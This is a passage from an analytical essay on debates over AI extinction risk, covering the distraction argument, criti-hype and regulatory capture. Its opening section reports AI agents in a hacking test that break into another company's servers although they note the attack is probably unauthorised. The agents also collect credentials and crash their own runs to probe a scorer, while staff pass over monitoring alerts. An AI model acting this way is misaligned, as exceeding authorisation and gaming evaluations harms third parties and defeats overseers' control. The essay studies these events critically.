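On one reading, the incident is evidence that AI systems now act outside their authorisation. According to KQED, OpenAI's models had instructions to hack but none to break into another company's servers. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and went ahead anyway. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the shared message board during the main phase of the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed" and called the incident a warning shot. Some people answered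 that the models had only done as they were told. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replied that in a sense they had, since OpenAI told them to find the answer, and that misalignment looks like this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident might be the last warning we get.

Other people blamed OpenAI. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) quotes Gebru, who called the company's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She wrote that she would have expected somebody to go to prison, but the press was talking about "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. This applies the 2023 statement's argument to a real case. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the argument at greater length in PBS's *What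 Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She said OpenAI had trained the agents to hack and to collaborate, then put them in an insecure environment without monitoring them. In her view, talk of autonomy was convenient for the company because it excused the negligence and advertised the product. She also distrusted the agents' written reasoning as evidence of intent, since it resembled the message boards where people hacked together in the early 2000s, and the models may have learned from those.

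OpenAI's disclosures support much of this. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the improvised message board, but the people on call advised against stopping it, saying this was unnecessary. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. The tests resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

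The builders were to blame, but the agents may still have exceeded their instructions, and Khlaaf is less convincing when she treats the two as alternatives. She compared the incident with Chernobyl to show that a reactor can run out of control without being intelligent. That is right, but the Chernobyl reactor did run out of control, and its designers and operators were at fault for that. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* similarly argues that laboratories are responsible for their models and do not fully control them.

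Even the Future of Life Institute used the language of accountability. Hamza Chaudhry, who works there on AI and national security, told Combs to imagine a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He said people would demand transparency and stronger guardrails rather than marvel at the chemical. Gebru could have said the same, though she and the institute had been on opposite sides of the pause letter three years earlier.

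A court may now have to consider loss of control and company liability together. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other alleged incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. The state is seeking penalties. The allegations remain unproven, but the state evidently sees no conflict between claiming that the agents were out of control and holding OpenAI liable.

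The authors' word "hypothetical" is therefore out of date for AI systems that break out of a test and attack somebody, but it still applies to extinction. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, personally estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is near zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out that measuring failures like this one does not show how likely a future catastrophe is.

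The incident gives some support to one step in the argument for extinction, the claim that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. The agents only had to pass a test, yet they collected passwords and access to other people's computers. But the argument also implies that a capable machine will resist being switched off, and Wijk and colleagues describe agents that deliberately crashed or ended their own runs because this gave the other agents information about the scorer.

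## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The pause letter of March 2023 mentioned propaganda and jobs, but the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, mentioned neither. In its single sentence, the signatories agreed that keeping AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", and they put this danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed. Besides the heads of the leading laboratories, the signatories include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of responsible AI after Gebru left.

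The Center for AI Safety kept its extinction statement short on purpose. It explained in a preamble that experts and journalists were already discussing many urgent risks from AI, but that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the world must also deal with the harm AI is already doing. Like the pause letter's FAQ, the release was separate from the text that signatories signed.

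### The replies

Emily Bender responded the same day. According to Goudarzi, Bender compared the warning to a monster in *Scooby-Doo*, the cartoon in which the monster usually turns out to be a person in a mask. She wrote that the "AI bros" were screaming about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasteful energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan asked whether the signatories believed their own warning. They pointed out that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat and that catastrophic climate change had probably begun. They argued that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything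 over to governments. This is a good challenge to chief executives but a weaker one to professors, who have no data centres to close and may think that the danger is ten years away and that preparing for it will take as long.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects further replies from the press. At RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, Gebru said in June 2023 that talk of AI as an existential threat was a "diversion tactic" by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. She asked why anyone should believe people who had praised the technology a few months earlier and now warned against it. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

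The same month *Nature* published an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". It argued that stories of doom encourage nations to race to develop AI, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion.

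The complaint predates the extinction statement. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo worried in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a scholar in the arts and humanities said that Tegmark and Bostrom tell wonderful stories about superintelligence. The scholar added that such stories are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

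The editorial annoyed the philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he wrote a reply. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Price thinks the risk of human extinction should be lower than that before people set it aside, and that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to show that it was. One objection is that this principle would let anyone forbid anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for a disaster from AI are far from tiny.

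Price is right that "stop talking" is bad advice about a danger that serious scientists believe in. But he agrees that time and money are limited, and his principle covers only when people may stop watching a danger. An editor can't use it to decide how to divide a page between that danger and a biased welfare algorithm.

The word "distraction" also assumes that the subject deserves less attention than it gets, and whether it does depends partly on how real the danger is. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has called existential risk from AI a ghost story. Häggström accepts that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the resources on something else. One can still ask whether talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from present harms without first settling how likely extinction is.

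### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn these replies into an argument with explicit steps. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The paper gives his affiliation on its first page. The authors do not attribute the reconstruction to Gebru or to any other critic. It runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation. Companies steer the discussion toward future risks. Politicians concentrate on laws about systems that may exist one day.
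2. If it has these four effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in AI rose. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and pictures, grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have both excited investors and alarmed researchers. They add that some of the new money could pay for work on present harms.

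They are less convincing about executives. They observe that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. They think executives are prominent because they were already powerful, since tobacco and energy companies dominated earlier debates by downplaying risks. Those cases show that executives can dominate a debate without talk of extinction, but such talk might still have helped AI executives.

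Swoboda and colleagues' weakest reply concerns how companies frame the debate. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that companies care about present harms to their brands. But Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, which is poor evidence of what executives talk about when they can choose the subject. Later that year whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that companies would rather suppress talk of all harms than exploit talk of extinction, but a company can silence its staff about risks while its chief executive discusses extinction on television.

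People who doubt that talk of extinction distracts from present harms have better evidence about politicians. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might do as much damage. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

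Swoboda and colleagues reply to the second premise that attention to one subject does not always come at the expense of another. They concede that talk of extinction could cause some distraction. For instance, somebody worried about present harms may want to spend money on removing bias and abuse from training data, while somebody worried about extinction may think this does nothing for the larger problem. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which is a fair judgment of the argument as they reconstructed it.

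### What is in limited supply?

Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument requires all four effects, so it fails if any one of them is missing. A critic who thinks legislators are working on the wrong laws could make a better argument from the last effect alone, without having to show that investors have also acted irrationally.

The four effects also omit many of the critics' complaints. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts "valuable resources" as well as legislative attention. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists blame reporters who keep inviting people who predict doom to speak. In the AI Now Institute's *OpenAI’s CEO Goes on a Diplomatic Charm Offensive*, the institute's managing director, Sarah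 Myers West, complains that most proposed rules address what AI might do in future and ignore "the here and now". Others say that safety research attracts students who might have worked on ethics.

In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. A campaign to make extinction a priority, they argued, therefore leaves less attention for other problems, such as climate change, pandemics and the present harms of AI.

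This version of the charge is right only if talk of extinction uses up some of a limited supply of attention, and if that attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. The second condition is harder to establish, because an article about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, but it may also replace one about a new phone.

Häggström describes the alternatives with a simple model. Suppose the public gives a total amount of attention *T* to the consequences of AI, of which *S* goes to safety and the rest, *E* = *T* − *S*, goes to ethics. If *T* is fixed, any attention safety gains comes from ethics. But if warnings of extinction make people more curious about AI in general, *T* grows too, and ethics gains attention whenever *T* grows by more than *S*. For example, if a newspaper prints ten more articles a month about extinction and, because readers have become interested,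 fifteen more about the consequences of AI in total, present harms get five more articles.

Safety researchers sometimes argue that the remedies for present harms and extinction risk also overlap. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's present problems could help prevent extinction. If that is true of a particular law, the time legislators spend on it serves both causes. But this doesn't help them choose between a law that addresses only present harms and one that addresses only extinction risk.

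Häggström found that the demands to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected both camps to accuse each other of stealing attention. Safety researchers hardly ever told him that ethicists' work annoyed them, but they were annoyed when ethicists told them to stop talking. Safety researchers may have complained less about competition for attention because they thought they were winning it.

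### Three experiments with headlines

One version of the distraction argument is psychological. According to BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), catastrophe "sells too well", and misinformation or threats to privacy look inconsequential beside the annihilation of humanity. If so, reading about extinction should make people worry less about bias.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each study, 69 in total, so that they could not pick one afterwards to suit the results.

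Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in writing from affecting the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be if they happened.

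The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A dash marks a rating that the study did not include.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
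| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Unsurprisingly, people who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it. In the first study, they also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what we would expect if the reading had distracted them from those harms.

In the second study, people's sense of how much present harms matter fell by 0.42 points, which is what we would expect if talk of extinction made bias look trivial. The corrected P value was 0.051, barely above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result should not be dismissed. But the fall did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. Calculated from the published figures, the third study's margin of error runs from a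 fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A true fall of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with that range.

Participants also thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps they found extinction too remote to take the question literally.

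The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias. Häggström describes a similar, earlier experiment by Friedrich, from 2023, in which people who had encountered AI safety concerns became more supportive of action on problems in AI ethics. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* nevertheless presents the later experiments as the first systematic data.

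But participants saw only five headlines, and they had already been exposed to a year of news about AI and extinction. The experiments measured the effect of a little more such news. They could not show what the same people would have thought if the warnings of 2023 had never appeared.

Participants using a rating scale also don't have to choose between concerns. They can give both bias and extinction a nine, while an editor who gives a column to one can't give it to the other. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank outcomes, and asked about a petition and AI policy, but their short article concentrates on the ratings. Even a ranking would show only what the public thinks. Editors, legislators and foundation directors decide under different pressures. A senator, for example, may spend a month on a subject that few of her voters care about.

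### Newspapers and governments

The evidence about institutions is weaker because researchers can't randomly choose which countries see headlines about extinction. Much of it comes from a 2023 review by Grunewald, which both Swoboda and colleagues and Häggström cite. Grunewald works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. He looked at laws, internet searches, Twitter followers and grants before and after spring 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news.

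Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright all increased. Prominent ethics researchers also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump. These increases are hard to reconcile with a collapse of interest in present harms. But general interest in AI was rising too, and ChatGPT could explain both trends. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the boom in investment to ChatGPT, so they should allow critics to explain the growing interest in AI ethics the same way. Searches for "AI ethics" may have risen a great deal, but less than they would have without the extinction statement.

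Grunewald tried to allow for this with a simple statistical model. He measured changes in standard deviations, which reflect how much each kind of search normally varies. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. He could not distinguish most of the other effects from zero. Perhaps the quarrel made a few critics better known without doing the same for the harms they study. Grunewald calls this evidence weak because other events could have affected both kinds of search, and a change of 0.1 standard deviations is too small to support much of a conclusion.

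Newspaper coverage is a more direct measure. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support the view that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. But a count of articles has the same difficulty, because it doesn't show whether editors would otherwise have used the space for another story about AI or for something unrelated.

Biden's executive order is probably the best evidence on policy. His officials wrote it in the months after the extinction statement, when any distraction should have been greatest, yet it still addressed discrimination, privacy and workers. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the people it was meant to protect soon lost its benefits, but there is little reason to blame the Center for AI Safety for that.

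The AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is better evidence for the critics. Myers West and Kak, in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, note that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned before the summit that "humanity could lose control of AI completely". They argued that such discussions are often far removed from the way people use AI today. By Grunewald's count, three of the summit's four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, which left one to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

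The organisers explained that countries could deal with bias and misinformation better through their own laws and existing international talks. Swoboda and colleagues defend them by analogy, arguing that a summit on the environment will concentrate on the climate, which is everyone's problem, and leave air pollution and habitat loss to national governments. The analogy is partly reasonable, but AI companies sell the same biased models across borders, and the people who label their data often live in a different country from the company's headquarters. A government could easily have chosen those subjects for a summit. Extinction took up most of the roundtables at one prominent event, but this does not show that Britain would otherwise have held an event about data workers.

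Newsom's decisions in California can also support either side. He signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, so the bills that became law addressed present harms. But legislators had spent months on the bill he vetoed, and a critic may wonder what else they could have passed in that time. Answering that would require knowing which other bills were pending and why they failed.

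### Grants and careers

Ethics organisations did not lose their main donors in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it granted another $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over how long.

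These figures from Grunewald's review rule out a sudden collapse, but not a slow decline. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have begun considering some of these grants before the extinction statement was published. The figures also cover only the ethics side, and DAIR could receive more money while its share of total funding for research on AI's harms falls.

A smaller share of funding would put ethicists at a disadvantage in competing for staff and politicians' time, but it would not prove that safety organisations had taken money from them. Whether they had depends on the donors. Ford and MacArthur gave to ethics groups before 2023 and continued to do so. A longtermist donor who pays for alignment research might otherwise have paid for pandemic research, in which case ethicists lost no money. Evidence of distraction is more likely to appear in government research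 budgets than in the accounts of private foundations, because the same officials may have to choose between a study of biased benefits decisions and a study of how to control future models.

Researchers' careers are the scarcest resource. A doctoral student who spends five years on alignment cannot spend them interviewing data workers. Again, it matters what she would have done instead. A mathematician who moved into AI because she feared extinction might otherwise have worked at a bank. But if she left sociology because safety scholarships paid better, the ethics researchers have a real complaint. Neither Grunewald's review nor Hoes and Gilardi's experiments include figures on what safety researchers would otherwise have done.

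The argument has become milder since 2023, at least in some places. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, still want people to talk less about superintelligence, but they complain about optimists as well as pessimists. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, says it also takes long-term risks seriously.

Narayanan, who had helped write one of the first replies to the extinction statement, went further. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think a survey of individual opinions could settle the matter, since the argument also concerns the coalitions that influence policy. But he thought the argument had failed for coalitions too. In his view, the ethics and safety camps had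 often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

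## Does talk of extinction serve the companies that build AI?

Even if warnings of extinction have not crowded out present harms, the companies that build AI may still profit from them. Critics describe three ways this could happen, and they often run them together:

1. Advertising: a product that might end the world must be powerful, so a warning helps to sell it.
2. Licensing: frightened legislators may demand a licence that OpenAI can afford and a start-up can't.
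3. Postponement: legislators may write rules for machines nobody has built yet, and leave companies free of liability for the ones they sell now.

Each of these motives would lead companies to act differently. If they use talk of danger as advertising, they would raise it with customers and investors, and stop when it starts to cost them sales. If they want licences, they would support binding laws, especially laws that are harder on smaller rivals. If they want to postpone regulation, they would welcome rules for future models and oppose rules for present ones.

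Licensing and postponement are both forms of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. But it is hard to accuse one law of both, because a licence keeps rivals out only if it is strict and comes soon, while a company that wants to delay regulation would prefer a weak or late law.

### Criti-hype and *The AI Con*

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong*, a 2021 Medium essay. He meant criticism that repeats inflated claims about a technology and so strengthens them. The critic accepts the company's account of what the product will do but presents the effects as harmful. For example, an author who warns that social media companies can control our minds confirms what those companies tell advertisers. VICE later based a podcast episode about AI doom on the essay.

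Vinsel was complaining mostly about journalists and academics who criticise technology, but the same could be said of some ethics researchers. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he faults progressive academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology but choose to study the latest hyped invention before many people use it or it has hurt anyone.

In August 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender made a similar argument about extinction in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that corporate laboratories support their posturing with pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and they urged the public and regulators not to fall for "this maneuver". The dangers they listed instead included wrongful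 arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages.

Hanna and Bender also described how company claims reach safety advocates. A laboratory publishes a report claiming that its model shows signs of intelligence or can solve problems that weren't in its training data. Nobody outside the company can check these claims, because it won't reveal the training data. "AI doomers" then cite the report as evidence that a machine might go rogue. This is criti-hype in Vinsel's sense. The pause letter is an example, since it relied on reports from OpenAI and Microsoft.

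Bender and Hanna begin *The AI Con* (2025) with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI destroying humanity. The answers ranged from zero to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of a supposedly world-ending technology while a few companies grow rich from other people's work and data. They would rather talk about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 after a search of 49 million photographs matched his driving licence to footage of someone else's theft. Three years later, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after another false match, even though she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the footage visibly was not.

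Bender and Hanna think the people who fear AI and the people who sell it make the same assumptions about it. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says "doomers" and "boosters" both believe AI is a single thing that is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will kill us all or solve all our problems. According to a review in Scroll.in, this shared faith in the technology lets companies keep control of its development.

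Many safety advocates do share the belief that powerful AI is coming soon. But the people who signed the pause letter did not think it inevitable, or they would have had no reason to ask anyone to stop. People who agree that AI will soon be powerful can still disagree about whether to build it. Bender and Hanna have a stronger case if they mean only that an investor who hears that AI may soon be powerful enough to destroy civilization can believe the claim about power, ignore the danger, and buy shares.

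Hanna adds that the two groups are often the same people, or move in the same circles. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a fair example, because he has promised enormous benefits from AI and signed the extinction statement. Her other example is wrong. She told KQED that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of two endings is human extinction, works at OpenAI. That author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024, before he wrote the scenario, because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose valuable shares as a result.

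Bender and Hanna also ask why people who say they worry about humanity's future are not working to cut carbon emissions. In an admiring review, *The ouroboros of hype*, Walters (2025) quotes their complaint that we see instead "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that consume more and more energy. This is a reasonable criticism of Altman but an odd one of the Future of Life Institute, which had asked the laboratories to stop racing to build larger models.

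### Does danger sell?

Bender told Marketplace that warnings of a world-ending monster are "a large distraction and a sales technique", because they imply that a company that might have built such a monster has built something extra special. An essay in The Wire Science calls doomsaying "great marketing" and says fear might reach people who never buy a chatbot, such as managers who worry about being left behind if they don't adopt AI and officials who decide they had better not let China get there first.

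OpenAI has at least once gained attention by calling a product dangerous. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers around the world described the program as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November. The company may well have been sincere, but its caution did it little harm and made it better known.

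A warning that a product is dangerous helps sell it only when the danger comes from a quality that customers want. A manufacturer of rat poison, for example, may be happy to say that its product is deadly. Similarly, a company that announces that its model is very good at hacking suggests to security firms that the model might be useful to them. But if the company announces that the model ignores instructions, it gives those firms a reason to buy a different one. Most arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend on the AI disobeying, so they are poor advertising for a system meant to do routine work such as answering email.

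Fear also doesn't seem to be necessary for raising money. As Swoboda and colleagues pointed out, ChatGPT's success could explain the investment boom without it. Nvidia has sold the most chips to the AI industry, and Jensen Huang, who runs it, has complained about doomsayers. In January 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* quoted Bender as saying that by AI, companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". If so, they can ask for it just as easily by promising benefits, such as a cure for cancer.

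The answer depends largely on whether the products are weak. Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions, and wrote that chatbots could not reason. If that were true, a warning that they might take over the world would be false advertising. But if the systems are capable, the warning could be accurate and also happen to impress investors. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, says the book's picture of AI would have been about right in 2020, and objects that the two admit they don't use the technology. One can study a product's effects without using it, but the complaint that the picture is outdated is serious. Bender and Hanna finished writing in late 2024, less than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

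### Who would a licence keep out?

In May 2023 Altman asked the United States Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could take a licence away. In *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the regulations Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured would be expensive to comply with and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. They discuss this under national security because, in their account, the two executives justified regulation as protection against criminals and terrorists. They do not blame the people who fear extinction for it.

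The fixed costs of regulation are harder for small companies to bear than for large ones. In October 2023, OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of about $1.3 billion a year. If a licence had required tests and paperwork costing five million dollars a year, OpenAI would have spent less than half of one per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with five million dollars in the bank would have had to close. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation for reasons like this.

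A legislator can avoid the problem by exempting small companies. Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed something similar in their May 2023 post *Governance of Superintelligence*. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold of capability without licences or audits. Such a rule would spare start-ups, but it could still hinder a company big enough to catch up with OpenAI in a year or two.

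A California bill, SB 1047, tested how companies would respond to the prospect of an actual law. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if they broke the rules and somebody got hurt. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement.

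Altman had signed that statement, and his company, OpenAI, opposed the bill. It wrote to Wiener that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it.

Most of the companies fought SB 1047, which is good evidence against the postponement theory. The bill dealt with catastrophes that future models might cause, and according to the theory, companies want that kind of law in place of liability for present harms. Their opposition is weaker evidence against the licensing theory. The bill would have burdened OpenAI and exempted every start-up that could not spend $100 million on a model, so a company that wanted protection from start-ups had no reason to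 support it. Many start-ups opposed the bill anyway, partly because they feared that Meta would stop giving away its models if it could be held responsible for what other people did with them.

The opposition continued after the veto. In 2025, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who prefer light regulation. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a similar safety bill there. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation should not be treated as company policy. Still, the fund's backers probably do not hope to turn the fear of catastrophe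 into law, since they paid for a campaign against a legislator who was trying to do so.

Anthropic is a better candidate for the charge of capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of the technology. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had been careful not to burden start-ups, and noted that SB 53 applied mainly to companies with revenues above $500 million.

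Amodei's answer addresses start-ups but leaves out Anthropic's larger competitors. Anthropic already published safety plans when it endorsed SB 53, so the law probably cost it less than it cost a rival that had never written one. The company also markets itself as the careful choice, and customers who worry about AI may be willing to pay for that. Anthropic therefore seems to benefit somewhat from fear of AI, but this doesn't settle whether it acts for that reason.

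Sacks and the ethics researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same suspicion. He thinks a company is frightening legislators into regulating too much, and wants the states to regulate less. Hanna and Bender think companies are frightening legislators into regulating the wrong things, and want stricter rules on surveillance, labour and data. Even if a legislator believes a company stands to gain from a safety bill, the bill still has to be judged on its contents.

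It is harder to argue that companies are using safety advocates when the advocates attack them. Activists from PauseAI have demonstrated outside OpenAI's offices. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025, want governments to stop all the leading companies from building more powerful systems. In the same year, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, another sponsor of SB 1047, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and Encode accused the company of intimidation. OpenAI might still profit from the advocates' warnings if they convince people that its technology is powerful, but it would stop profiting if the advocates got that technology banned.

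### Future models in place of present ones

The strongest written evidence for postponement is the post in which Altman and his colleagues proposed the threshold. They wrote that existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that society's usual ways of handling such risks seemed adequate. They asked lawmakers not to dilute their focus on superintelligence by applying the same standards to much weaker systems. A regulator who followed this advice would have imposed few new rules on ChatGPT.

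A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described OpenAI's correspondence with the European Commission about the EU's AI Act, a law about existing systems. Perrigo had obtained the correspondence through freedom of information requests. The Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency and human oversight. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials at a meeting in Brussels that they were worried the Act would count general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September, the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

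One proposed amendment would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or pictures that people might mistake for a human's authentic work. "Stochastic Parrots" had warned about this harm. OpenAI recommended dropping the amendment and relying on another part of the Act, which required companies to label such material. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in schools and offices, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check.

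The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and gave the makers of large "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its precautions, but objected when anyone suggested making those precautions the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and that it supported the Act's aims.

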